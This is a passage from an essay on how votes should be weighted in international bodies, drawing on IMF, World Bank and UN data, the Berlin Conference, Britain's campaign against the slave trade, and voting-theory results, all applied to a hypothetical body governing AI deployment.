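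Druschke and Nievas measured countries' alignment with major powers by counting cooperation agreements, which cover everything from student exchanges to environmental projects. They classed a developing country as aligned with the G7 if it had signed more of these agreements with G7 members in the previous five years than three quarters of developing countries had. For the UN, they counted agreements with the five permanent members of the Security Council instead. They also tried a stricter test, which required a defence alliance or a free trade agreement with any of these powers. The table compares the share of each institution's money that aligned countries received in 2010–2023 with their share of the developing world's population. The World Bank figures are for its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD).

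| How alignment is measured | World Bank (IBRD) | IMF | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreements | 70% of money, 52% of people | 67% of money, 6% of people | 20% of money, 26% of people |
| Cooperation agreements, without China and India | 69% of money, 36% of people | 67% of money, 12% of people | 82% of money, 82% of people |
| Alliance or trade agreement | 82% of money, 53% of people | 68% of money, 6% of people | 52% of money, 87% of people |

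Druschke and Nievas stress the contrast between about 70% at the World Bank and the IMF and 20% at the UN. The 20% isn't reliable, because it rises to 82% when they leave out China and India and reclassify the remaining countries. The comparison with population is much more reliable, because on every measure aligned countries get more than their population share from the World Bank and the IMF, and no more than that share from the UN.

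However, the comparison looks at friends of the G7 on one side and friends of the UN Security Council's permanent members on the other. G7 members often want the same things, but the permanent members include the United States, Russia and China, which often disagree. If UN aid followed each of their wishes, it might still show no clear pattern. We therefore can't tell from the UN figures alone whether equal voting prevents favouritism or whether the favours cancel out.

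The IMF's percentages also depend on a few very large loans. In November 2025 the IMF had 21 active programmes worth $115 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Mexico, Argentina and Ukraine accounted for more than half of that amount. A country may get a very large loan because it has powerful allies, because it is in severe financial trouble, or both.

Druschke and Nievas used regressions to separate these explanations as far as they could. Among countries with similar GDP and population in the same year, those with a G7 defence alliance received about 80% more from the IBRD and 177% more from the IMF. They found no such link at the UN. Adding controls for trade, democracy and the quality of government didn't change the main results.

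They then compared countries with their own past. Each extra cooperation agreement with the G7 was associated with about 1.5% more IBRD lending and 3.8% more IMF lending. But in this test, each extra agreement with the permanent members was also associated with about 2.6% more UN money, which makes the contrast less clear. Druschke and Nievas argue that the test answers a different question from theirs, which is whether institutions favour some countries over others.

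Their best evidence about cause comes from elections. If the World Bank favours friendly governments, lending should fall when voters remove one. After such elections, IBRD lending fell by about 36% relative to lending after elections that removed less friendly governments. In the year-by-year data, though, much of this gap arose because lending rose after the less friendly governments left. Comparing average lending before and after each election gave a gap of about 33%, which came from a fall in lending to countries that had lost a friendly government. IMF lending showed no clear effect, perhaps because the IMF lends mainly in crises.

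Druschke and Nievas describe their results as evidence of a systematic pattern, which seems right, and don't claim to have proved that voting power causes favouritism. The pattern is strongest for the IBRD, where several different tests agree.

Richer members also have more votes in the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, but the regressions show no consistent favouritism there. A formula based on population, income and performance decides most of the fund's lending. This suggests that strong members need discretion as well as votes to help their friends, and that a fixed rule can remove much of that discretion.

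The three-state example assumes that a majority takes whatever it wants. Druschke and Nievas describe a milder process in a simple model with two members, where the institution maximises their welfare in proportion to their votes. In one version, the first member's benefit rises with the logarithm of *θ*, the share of spending that suits it, and the second member's benefit rises with the logarithm of 1 − *θ*. If the first member has a share *ω* of the votes, the institution maximises

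*ω* log *θ* + (1 − *ω*) log(1 − *θ*),

and the best choice is *θ* = *ω*. A member with 70% of the votes gets 70% of the spending it wants. Even an institution that weighs everybody's interests will tilt towards the strong if it takes the weights from their contributions.

None of this shows that the loans did more harm than good, because money that goes to a friendly country can still build a useful power station. The loss is what the same money could have done somewhere needier, and Druschke and Nievas don't try to measure that.

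### Decisions that add to the deciders' power

A decision can also change who wins the next vote. Suppose the three states, A, B and C, start with 45%, 30% and 25% of the votes, and recalculate these shares every year by computing power. A needs a partner, so it offers B a part in the risky deployment. B accepts, and its people gain 2 million units. A spends its profits on data centres while C struggles with the damage, and the next year A has 52% of the votes and C has 18%. A can now pass Proposal 2 without B's support, and under that proposal B's people lose 8 million units. B would have done better to refuse the first offer, but it would have needed to foresee the second vote to know that.

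The IMF's history only partly supports this worry. The American share of the votes has halved, from about 33% at the start to 16.49% today, so early power didn't simply grow. But the United States can still veto amendments to the Fund's founding agreement, because in 1978, as its share was heading below 20%, the members raised the required majority from 80% to 85%.

China's voting share at the IMF has lagged far behind its economy since the 1980s. A reform that took effect in 2016 raised the share from 3.7% to about 6.1%. According to reports cited in GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, if the IMF applied its quota formula again, China would gain more than 7 percentage points, and the United States would lose about 2.5 points and its veto. Changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, so the United States can block this.

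World Bank members have a right to keep their share when the Bank raises new capital. Vestergaard and Wade argue that this lets any member veto a cut in its share of the vote. They add that the United States has resisted a large increase for China, Japan has been determined not to fall behind China, and European governments have been reluctant to give up seats.

In 2023 the IMF's members approved a general increase in quotas that leaves each member's share of the votes unchanged. Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, present this as an advantage for the United States, which keeps its veto. Even so, Congress still hadn't approved American participation in December 2025, and the increase couldn't take effect without it. In May 2026 the Fund gave members another six months, until 15 November, to consent (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). Under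 the guiding principles for future reform that the IMF (2026) published in April, shares should better reflect members' places in the world economy, but no single review should change a member's share too much.

Druschke and Nievas give one reason why systems that tie votes to contributions are hard to reform. Asking rich members to pay more also gives them more control, so poor members can't pay a smaller share without losing influence. At the UN, the size of a country's contribution doesn't affect its vote. In 1989 the ten poorest members were paying about 17 times as large a share of their GDP as the G7. The General Assembly later cut the minimum contribution, most sharply in 1998, and no country lost its vote as a result. This evidence shows powerful members keeping their power more than increasing it, but their power could grow more easily in an AI body. Profits from an approved AI system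 can pay for more computing power within a year or two, whereas a loan to a friendly country does little to enlarge the lender's economy.

### Berlin, 1884–85

In November 1884 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, brought delegates from fourteen states to Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new colonies in Africa. Twelve of the states were European, and the other two were the United States and the Ottoman Empire. No African government had a seat, although the Sultan of Zanzibar had asked for one.

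In February 1885, the delegates in Berlin signed an agreement that provided for free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers. A state that claimed a new stretch of the African coast had to notify the others and establish real authority there. The signatories also promised to protect the local population and help suppress slavery. Most of Africa's colonial borders came from later deals between pairs of governments, although popular accounts often say the delegates drew the map in Berlin.

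Around the same time, the powers recognised a private association controlled by King Leopold II of Belgium as the government of a vast territory on the Congo. Leopold had presented it as a humanitarian and free-trading project, but he ran it for profit, and his agents forced people to collect rubber through hostage-taking, mutilation and killing. Some estimates put the population loss as high as 10 million, though nobody had counted the inhabitants beforehand. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908, after an international campaign.

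Votes at the Berlin Conference were not weighted, and they didn't need to be, because the governments present could all gain and the people who would be harmed were absent. The case resembles Proposal 1, but with C excluded from the decision. Leopold didn't represent the Belgian public either, since he held the Congo in his own name. The rule on coastal claims favoured states that could afford to send troops and officials, so the governments that wrote it benefited from power they already had. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914.

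The conference was only partly to blame for that, since the scramble for colonies had begun before the delegates met and would probably have continued without them. The agreement reduced the risk that the colonial powers would fight one another over colonies, which helped them but not the people they conquered.

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is an example of a strong state forcing through a measure that other governments would have rejected. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807. Over the next sixty years the Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed some 150,000 people. By a common estimate, the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year, including lost trade.

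Britain used both money and naval force as bargaining power to end the slave trade. It paid Spain £400,000 for a treaty to end the trade. When Brazil failed to enforce its own ban, Parliament authorised the navy in 1845 to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 British warships attacked them in Brazil's ports. Brazil passed an effective law within months. Traders landed more than 50,000 captives there in 1849, a few thousand in 1851, and almost none soon afterwards.

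An equal vote of the governments involved would probably have delayed the end of the Atlantic slave trade. Brazil, Spain and Portugal profited from the trade, and the United States refused until 1862 to let British crews search its ships. Giving African governments votes might not have helped, because the kings of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, sold captives and resisted British pressure to stop. The people whom traders might capture next had the most to gain from a ban, but no government represented them.

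But Britain's power had helped the slave traders just as much. Before 1807, British ships had carried more than 3 million Africans across the Atlantic, and the navy had protected those ships. British policy changed because of a long campaign at home, which formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano helped lead. About 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, but Parliament didn't abolish it until 1807. If the campaign had failed, the same navy could have kept the trade going.

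Suppressing the slave trade also increased Britain's power. In 1851 British ships bombarded Lagos, a major slave port, and replaced its king with a rival who agreed to ban the trade. Ten years later Britain annexed the town, citing the slave trade as one reason. Lagos then became a base for the conquest of what is now Nigeria.

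## Voting weights that would maximise total welfare

Governments settled the voting weights at the IMF and Intelsat by bargaining. Economists have asked which weights an organisation's members should choose if their only aim were to maximise their citizens' total welfare. Each country's weight would depend on how many people it has, how strongly they feel about the issues, and how faithfully their government votes on their behalf. Wealth and armed force would matter only if they affected one of these.

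### What a vote leaves out

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, consider a union in which each country sends one representative, who votes either for a proposed change or for the status quo. The vote does not show how divided the country is. If 62% of the people in a country of 50 million favour a proposal and 38% oppose it equally strongly, adopting it pleases 12 million more people than it disappoints. The representative votes yes, as they would if all 50 million were in favour.

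Nobody who sees only the votes can recover the true figure, so the best substitute is an average. Let *u*<sub>k</sub> be what citizen *k* gains from a proposal, with a loss counted as a negative gain. Country *i* then gets one weight for its yes votes and another for its no votes:

*w*<sub>i</sub><sup>yes</sup> = E[Σ*u*<sub>k</sub> | *i* votes yes]

*w*<sub>i</sub><sup>no</sup> = −E[Σ*u*<sub>k</sub> | *i* votes no]

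Here Σ adds up the gains of the country's citizens, and E averages over all the proposals that might come up. The union adopts a proposal when the yes votes have more total weight than the no votes.

Barberà and Jackson prove that no other rule based on the representatives' votes gives higher expected total utility, provided that preferences are independent across countries, so that knowing the views of people in one country doesn't help predict the views of people in another. Each country's vote is then the only evidence we have about its own citizens, and the yes weights minus the no weights equal the expected total gain from the proposal. Adopting a proposal only when that difference is positive therefore maximises expected total utility, given the votes.

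In their simplest example, two countries have one inhabitant each and a third has three. Everyone is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, and gets 1 if the decision goes their way and −1 if it doesn't. With votes proportional to population, the third country decides everything. But its three inhabitants agree unanimously only a quarter of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, for a surplus of 1, so the average surplus behind the country's vote is 1.5. The efficient weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5, and any two countries can outvote the other one. A vote of all five people would do better still:

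| Rule | Decisions that go against the majority of the five people | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Votes proportional to population | 6 in 32 | 1.5 |
| Efficient weights | 2 in 32 | 1.75 |
| Referendum of all five people | None | 1.875 |

The small countries get more votes per person because their votes carry more information per person, not out of fairness to them. The same formula can leave them with no influence. If the third country had seven inhabitants, its weight would be about 2.19, enough to outvote the other two together, and total welfare would still be as high as any voting rule for representatives could make it.

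### The square root of population, or population itself

To turn populations into weights, we need to know how much people within a country tend to agree with each other. Barberà and Jackson imagine that each country consists of equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks form their views independently.

Suppose every block has a million people, so larger countries have more blocks. Blocks that disagree partly cancel each other out, as heads and tails do in coin tosses. In 100 tosses the average gap between heads and tails is about 8, and in 10,000 tosses it is about 80, so a hundred times as many tosses produce only ten times the gap. For the same reason, a country's weight should grow with the square root of its population, at least once it has more than a few blocks.

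Now suppose that every country has the same number of blocks, say ten, and larger countries have larger blocks. Disagreements between blocks then cancel out to the same degree in every country, so the weights should be proportional to population.

The two assumptions give very different weights. If the square-root rule is right, a country with about India's population (1,450 million) should get about 17 times the weight of a country with about New Zealand's (5 million). If weights should be proportional to population, it should get 290 times the weight.

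Lionel Penrose first proposed a square-root rule in 1946, during the debate over the design of the United Nations, to give every voter equal influence. Beisbart and Hartmann report in *Welfarism and the assessment of social decision rules* that Sweden once proposed it for the European Union, and that the French president Jacques Chirac asked what the political significance of the square root was. The weights that EU governments agreed in the Nice Treaty of 2000 were close to the square-root rule. Barberà and Jackson found that their formula with blocks of a million people explained 96% of the variation in those weights, while population explained 81%. The draft EU constitution of 2003 used population instead.

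The square-root rule looks much less plausible given what it implies about national votes. If every individual formed a view independently, a yes-or-no vote would typically produce a margin of about 1,800 votes in a country of 5 million, and about 30,000 in a country of 1,450 million. National votes are almost never that close, because the people of a country share news, laws, employers and a history. If those shared influences produced an average margin of four percentage points in every country, the margins would be 200,000 and 58 million people, and their ratio would again be 290, the same as the ratio of the populations. *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* treats it as well known that proportional weights maximise expected welfare when people's views are linked in this way within countries but not between them.

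*On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) shows that even weak influences shared by a country's citizens can overturn the square-root rule. Its goal, like Penrose's, is equal influence for every citizen. Its model covers choices along a scale, such as a tax rate, where each representative wants what the country's median voter wants. If all citizens are independent, the median of a large country rarely strays far from the centre. Its representative therefore already casts the deciding vote more often than others do, and square-root weights are enough to give its citizens equal influence. Shared national influences make the median vary more and remove that advantage, so square-root weights are no longer enough.

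Even tiny influences can change the weights greatly. If they vary only a thousandth as much as opinions vary between individuals, the ratio of weights between the countries of 1,450 million and 5 million people rises from 17 to about 250 on Kurz and colleagues' formula for normally distributed opinions. Kurz and colleagues don't recommend one rule for every organisation, but they warn that assuming independence needs a special justification. Barberà and Jackson expect the truth to lie between their two cases, since the smallest countries probably have fewer blocks than the largest but more than one.

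Giving every state one vote can also be justified on welfare grounds, though with a different aim. In *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives*, Beisbart and Bovens look for weights that would make people's expected welfare as equal as possible. If everyone in a country has the same interests, each person's welfare depends on how often that country gets its way, so equal welfare requires equal votes. Maximising total welfare would still require votes in proportion to population.

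### What power adds

Barberà and Jackson's formula gives a country more weight when its people have more to gain or lose from a decision. Chips, money and weapons don't appear in it. A country with a large AI industry may deserve extra weight if its people have more at stake, but the industry itself doesn't justify it. A country gets no extra weight for being able to do well without a deal, or to hurt the others badly if the talks fail.

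The United States has about 340 million of the 750 million people in the eight democracies that Forethought thinks most likely to join a project to build AGI. It would get about 45% of the votes if they were weighted by population, and about 26% if they were weighted by the square root of population. Forethought's separate proposal for a joint project would give it 52%, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Even the 45% is high only because people outside the eight countries aren't counted, as the United States has about 4% of the world's people.

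A government's vote also has to tell us something about its citizens. Barberà and Jackson point out that a large country may deserve less weight than a small one if its ruler votes without regard to what the population wants. To see how much less, suppose that everyone in a country gains or loses 1 unit from each proposal, and that gains and losses are equally likely. If the government votes for its people's interests with probability *q*, a country of *n* people should have a weight of *n*(2*q* − 1):

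| Country | Population | How often the vote matches the people's interests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dictatorship | 1,000 million | 50% | 0 |
| Slightly more responsive dictatorship | 1,000 million | 52% | 40 million |
| Medium-sized democracy | 60 million | 90% | 48 million |

A ruler whose vote matched the people's interests less than half the time would get a negative weight, so a yes vote would count against a proposal. No organisation could use such a rule for long, because the ruler would start voting the other way.

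The dictatorship gets a low weight because its ruler's vote is a poor guide to what is good for its billion people, whose welfare counts in the total as much as anyone else's. Taking votes from the ruler improves decisions, but it doesn't show what would be good for the population. Surveys might, where people can answer freely. Democracies can also get low weights, since a government that follows its AI companies on AI policy may vote against the interests of most of its citizens.

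Powerful governments would probably reject weights like these. Macé and Treibich account for this in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*. If efficiency were the only concern, groups would get weights in proportion to their stakes. But when groups can refuse to join, the best rule gives extra weight to those with the least incentive to cooperate, and when nobody can enforce decisions, some may need a veto. Bargaining power therefore affects the weights, but only because it limits what the groups can achieve.

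### How many votes a change should need

The threshold depends on something else: whether people who favour the status quo feel more strongly than people who favour change. Let *g* be the ratio between the two. If *g* is 3, each no vote represents three times as large a loss as the gain behind a yes vote from the same country. When *g* is the same for every country, a proposal does more good than harm if the weight in favour is more than *g* times the weight against. The share of the total weight in favour must therefore exceed

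*g*/(*g* + 1).

| How much more strongly supporters of the status quo feel (*g*) | Share of the weighted vote needed for change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

We can also start with a threshold and calculate the *g* that would make it efficient. Barberà and Jackson estimate that the Nice Treaty's threshold of 73.9% would be efficient if *g* were about 3, and the draft constitution's 65% if it were about 1.86. The 85% that the IMF requires for major decisions would be efficient if *g* were about 5.7.

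This is the best argument for requiring large majorities before anyone deploys a dangerous AI system. If opponents would lose nine times as much from the system as supporters would gain, then it should need 90% of the vote. But the argument assumes that nothing happens unless the proposal passes. Suppose instead that companies may deploy the system unless the members vote to stop them. The status quo is now the dangerous option, and the people who want to keep it are the ones with little at stake. So *g* is 1/9, and the correct threshold is 10%:

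| What happens without a decision | What the members vote on | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may deploy the system | Whether to permit it | 90% |
| Anyone may deploy the system | Whether to stop it | 10% |

These two rules have the same result, because under both the system goes ahead only if about nine tenths of the members want it. The danger is in setting a high threshold because a decision is important, without considering what happens if the vote fails. Suppose stopping the system requires 90% support and gets 70%, so the proposal fails. Of every 100 people, 70 would each have gained 9 units from stopping it and 30 would each have lost 1, so together they are 600 units worse off than if the proposal had passed.

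No worldwide body has to approve a new AI system before its release, so restraining developers internationally requires a new agreement. A supermajority rule makes that agreement harder to reach, which protects developers. If a treaty instead prohibited large systems until its members approved them, the same rule would protect everyone else by making approval harder. The choice of default can therefore matter more than whether the threshold is two thirds or three quarters.

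Prohibition isn't always the safer default. A blocked system might have detected cyberattacks or found treatments for disease, in which case the people it would have helped have a lot to lose from delay. Barberà and Jackson's *g* is also an average over all the proposals an organisation expects to consider. An AI body that used the same threshold for setting technical standards and for shutting down a dangerous system would probably have the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

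If *g* differs between countries, no single threshold works. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three countries' votes each have a weight of 1, except for the third country's no vote, which has a weight of more than 2. The best rule lets the third country veto any proposal and otherwise follows the majority. They compare this to the vetoes in the UN Security Council, but the great powers received those because of their strength. On welfare grounds, a veto should go to a country that would suffer far more from a bad decision than the others would gain, even if that country is small and weak.

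### When countries' interests are linked

All these weights rely on the assumption that preferences are independent across countries, which Barberà and Jackson call restrictive. An accident with an AI system could harm many countries at once, and countries that export AI services will often want the opposite of what their customers want. When interests are linked, a country's vote is also evidence of what people elsewhere want, and fixed weights may be unable to use all the information in the votes.

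Imagine four countries of equal size, two in the East and two in the West. When both countries in a region vote yes, the proposal meets a serious need there and each gains 5 units. When they disagree, the need is slight, so the one voting yes gains only 1. A country that votes no always loses 2.

| Countries that vote yes | Total gain | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the East | +6 | Adopt |
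| Both in the West | +6 | Adopt |
| One in each region | −2 | Reject |

No set of fixed weights can produce these decisions. The two eastern countries must be able to pass a proposal together, and so must the two western ones, so the four countries' votes must total more than twice the threshold. But an eastern and a western country must not be able to pass one together, and the four countries form two such pairs, so their votes must also total no more than twice the threshold.

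Beisbart and Hartmann (2010) explain in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies* that, in general, the best rule may be just a list of the right decision for every pattern of votes. Representatives would have to look up the result after each vote, and some might benefit from voting against their own country's interests.

Beisbart and Hartmann therefore kept to simple weights and tested them in simulations. For each version of a model of the 27-member European Union, they generated 2 million random proposals and gave each country a weight proportional to its population raised to a power *α*. An *α* of 0 means equal votes, 0.5 means square-root weights and 1 means weights proportional to population. The table shows the *α* that produced the highest average welfare when the threshold was 50%.

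| How countries' interests are linked | If people in a country are otherwise independent | If people in a country fully agree |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5 | 1 |
| All countries share a common tendency | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| East and west pull in opposite directions | 0.78 | 1 |
| The four largest and the rest pull in opposite directions | 0.9 | 1 |

Beisbart and Hartmann conclude that the earlier results are fairly stable, except when groups of countries have opposed interests. The last row shows why opposition matters. The four largest countries had 54% of the people but would have had only 34% of the votes under the square-root rule, so the smaller population would usually have won. When countries mostly want the same thing, mistakes in the weights do less harm because most rules produce the same decision.

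Disputes over AI could easily divide countries into those that host the leading developers and those that don't. If so, total welfare in the simulations is highest when weights are closer to population than to its square root. The simulations use invented preferences, though, and nobody has estimated these links for votes on AI.

Other models produce different formulas. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) looks for weights that would bring a council's votes as close as possible to the popular vote. When groups' votes are partly linked, the best weight is a fixed amount for every group plus an amount proportional to its population. The US Electoral College has this form, since each state gets two votes plus a number based on its population. In some cases, however, the model gives the smallest groups negative weights, which is a reason not to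 apply such formulas mechanically.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Fixed weights have to suit the average proposal, so an organisation that could set new weights for each decision could do better. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. By this principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Individual rights also fit the principle, because nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person thinks.

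Suppose that voters must choose between options *x* and *y*, and let *I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) measure how well voter *i* would fare under *x*. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give that voter a weight of

|*f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)) − *f*(*I*<sub>i</sub>(*y*))|,

where *f* can give extra importance to people who are badly off. With *f*(*I*) = *I*, the weight is simply the size of the person's gain or loss. If everybody votes for the option that is better for them, the votes for *x* add up to everything its supporters would gain, and the votes for *y* to everything they would lose by *x*. The larger total wins, so the vote always picks the option with the higher welfare. This works even when interests are linked across countries, because the weights describe the actual decision instead of an average one. In the example of states A, B and C, it would reverse all three results.

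*Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013) gives an example of what can happen when votes are equal instead of weighted in this way. A pub asks its customers to vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of them desperately want football, another third hate entrance fees, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds mildly prefer the opposite. Every group loses the vote it cares about, so nobody comes.

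Officials who know how much a decision matters to people still need a vote to find out which option those people prefer. For example, it may be obvious that a rule on AI translation matters enormously to a country with a large translation industry, but unclear whether its people would rather restrict the technology or sell services that use it.

The weights must also be specific to each pair of options. A country might care a lot about whether there is a licensing system for AI, but hardly at all about which of two licensing systems is chosen. When governments vote, the relevant figure is a country's net stake. If half of its people would each gain 10 units and the other half would each lose 10, the country's net stake is zero, however strongly its citizens feel.

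Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle nearly reverses weighting by bargaining power. They count threats and bribes as illegitimate sources of influence, unlike good arguments, which persuade other voters. In principle, they would make the sum of a person's formal votes and illegitimate influence proportional to that person's stakes. A state that can threaten to withhold chips would then get fewer formal votes, since the threat already gives it influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that nobody could make such adjustments precisely, and would prefer to prohibit or counteract the influence where possible.

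Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that votes should be proportional to how much a decision affects people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey agree, but Angell and Huseby base this on people's right to shape their own lives. They object that Brighouse and Fleurbaey let a theory of justice determine the stakes by giving priority to the worst off.

Their first objection is that extra votes for disadvantaged people may not help them. Misguided voters might elect a leader who makes them poorer, which would give them even more votes with which to re-elect the leader. This is a real difficulty for anyone who chooses weights for the sake of welfare, because the theorem assumes that people vote for what is actually good for them. A country with a great deal at stake can still misjudge the risks of an AI system. (Whether better judges should have more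 votes is a separate question.)

Angell and Huseby also argue that building one theory of justice into the weights takes a decision away from the voters, who disagree about justice. This objection is strong among states, which disagree even more. It also applies to adding up welfare without giving priority to the worst off, since that view is contested too. But the weight in the formula depends on the size of the change, so Angell and Huseby go too far when they say that two equally well-off people would get equal weights even if a decision affected one of them much more. If *f* is the square root and both people start at 100, someone who could fall to 25 gets a weight of 5, and someone who could fall to 81 gets a weight of 1.

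Another worry is that rich people would get more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large interest, and that a poor community's interest in keeping its way of life may outweigh a billionaire's interest in a profitable investment. For countries, the answer depends on how stakes are measured. An AI body that measured them in dollars would favour rich countries, much as Negishi weights do in climate models.

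### Who reports the stakes

Even rough estimates of stakes would help. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give the example of a city that votes on whether to allow taller buildings. Renters who might otherwise lose their homes make up 10% of residents, and each would gain 100 units from the change. The other 90% are homeowners, who would each lose 1. The majority rejects the plan, although the renters would gain more than ten times as much in total as the homeowners would lose. An official who estimated that each renter had only 20 times as much at stake as each homeowner would be wrong by a factor of five, but would still give the renters enough votes to win.

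With several options, even knowing each voter's single stake exactly doesn't guarantee the best choice. Flanigan and colleagues show that if people vote for their favourite of four options, and each vote is weighted by the gap between that voter's best and worst outcomes, the winner will always provide at least a quarter of the welfare that the best option would. This guarantee weakens in proportion to the error in the estimated stakes. Without any information about stakes, no non-random voting rule can guarantee any fixed fraction.

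Governments, however, would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their stakes. If a treaty let each state report its own stake, up to some maximum, every state that cared about the result would report the maximum, and the system would revert to one vote per state. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, voters do best by voting honestly. The incentive to cheat therefore arises earlier, when the weights are being set.

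Outside measures, such as the share of a country's workers in jobs that AI could replace, would be harder to fake. But governments would bargain over which measures to use, as they do over the IMF's quota formula, and strong states would again have the advantage. The measures would also depend on forecasts of the risks, which governments dispute.

Some voting rules are designed to get honest information from the voters themselves. In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) study rules that treat all voters alike and choose between two options. They find that asking voters how strongly they feel sometimes improves on a majority rule based only on which option they prefer, but never when there are just two voters.

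One way to discourage exaggeration is to give each voter a fixed number of votes to spread over several issues, as Flanigan and colleagues propose. A state that exaggerated its interest in chip exports would then have fewer votes left for safety tests. Quadratic voting, which Posner and Weyl (2015) propose for democratic politics in *Voting Squared*, relies on a similar trade-off. Giving every voter the same number of votes works best when they have about the same total stake across the issues. If AI would affect a poor country's jobs, security and elections, that country would still get no more votes than one with little to lose on any of them.

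## Weighting by good judgement, and whether power stands in for it

Whether an AI system is safe to release is a question of fact, and on such questions we might give more votes to members who are right more often. Powerful states could then deserve extra weight if they are also better judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right when voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and that voters judge independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% if *p* is above one half and falls if *p* is below one half.

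| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

This is an argument for a large assembly of states only if most of them judge AI risks better than a coin toss would.

### What a better judge's vote is worth

Condorcet's voters are all equally good. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule for voters who differ, as did Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. Each voter should get a weight of

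log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the answer with more weight behind it should win. No other rule is right more often, provided that the votes are independent, both answers are equally likely to be correct before anybody votes, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) gives the odds that a voter is right. A voter who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum of weighted votes. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because the odds are 1 to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

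Suppose one state is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. If the first state calls an AI system safe and the other four all call it dangerous, the odds that the first state is right are 9 to 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 9 to 5. The first state is more likely to be right even when all the others disagree, so the best rule always follows it.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct decision |
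|---|---|
| The best judge | 90% |
| All five, with one vote each | 79% |
| One state, picked at random | 66% |
| A weaker judge that holds most of the votes | 60% |

Giving control to the most powerful state therefore produces either the best result here or the worst, depending on whether that state is the best judge. It beats equal voting only if there is more than a 62% chance that it is.

Giving the best judge complete control isn't always the most accurate way to decide. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of two experts, who are each right 90% of the time, and three other people, who are each right 60% of the time. Following one expert gives 90% accuracy, and equal votes give 87.7%. The best rule follows the experts when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when the experts disagree, which gives 92.7% accuracy.

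Mistakes about dangerous technology are rarely equally bad. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, explains that how bad each error is and the odds before the vote affect only the threshold, not the weights. If approving a dangerous system would be ten times as bad as blocking a safe one, the council should approve only when the odds of safety are better than 10 to 1. The best judge's yes gives odds of 9 to 1, so the best judge now needs at least three of the four weaker judges to agree before a system is approved, but can still block one alone.

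### Judges without a track record

To use these weights, a council would have to know how often each state is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) studies what happens when this has to be estimated from past performance. If a state was right in nine of ten earlier cases, the obvious estimate is 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to above 99%. Its correct weight could therefore be anywhere from a tenth of the weight we would give it to almost three times that weight. A state with ten correct answers out of ten would get an infinite weight. For short records, the paper analyses a more cautious rule that weights each judge by the estimated accuracy minus one half, so a judge with a perfect record gets a weight of only 0.5.

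Governments have almost no record of judging frontier AI systems, and some of their mistakes would stay hidden, because if a council blocks a system, nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. A government can also have a good record without good judgement. If one system in a hundred is disastrous, a government that approves everything will be right 99% of the time, even though its votes give no information about which systems are dangerous.

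### Do powerful states judge AI better?

Without track records, a council might use power as a rough guide to competence. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, but the American and British governments have institutes that have tested leading companies' models before release. A government that can examine a model and question its designers ought to judge it better than one that relies only on what the company publishes.

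The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, offers a precedent for giving technically advanced states a special role. Each year the outgoing 35-member board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice this has filled 13 seats. The agency's full membership elects the other 22, with seats set aside for each region. The designated states get their seats for their technical knowledge, but every board member has one vote, so the 13 can't outvote the other 22.

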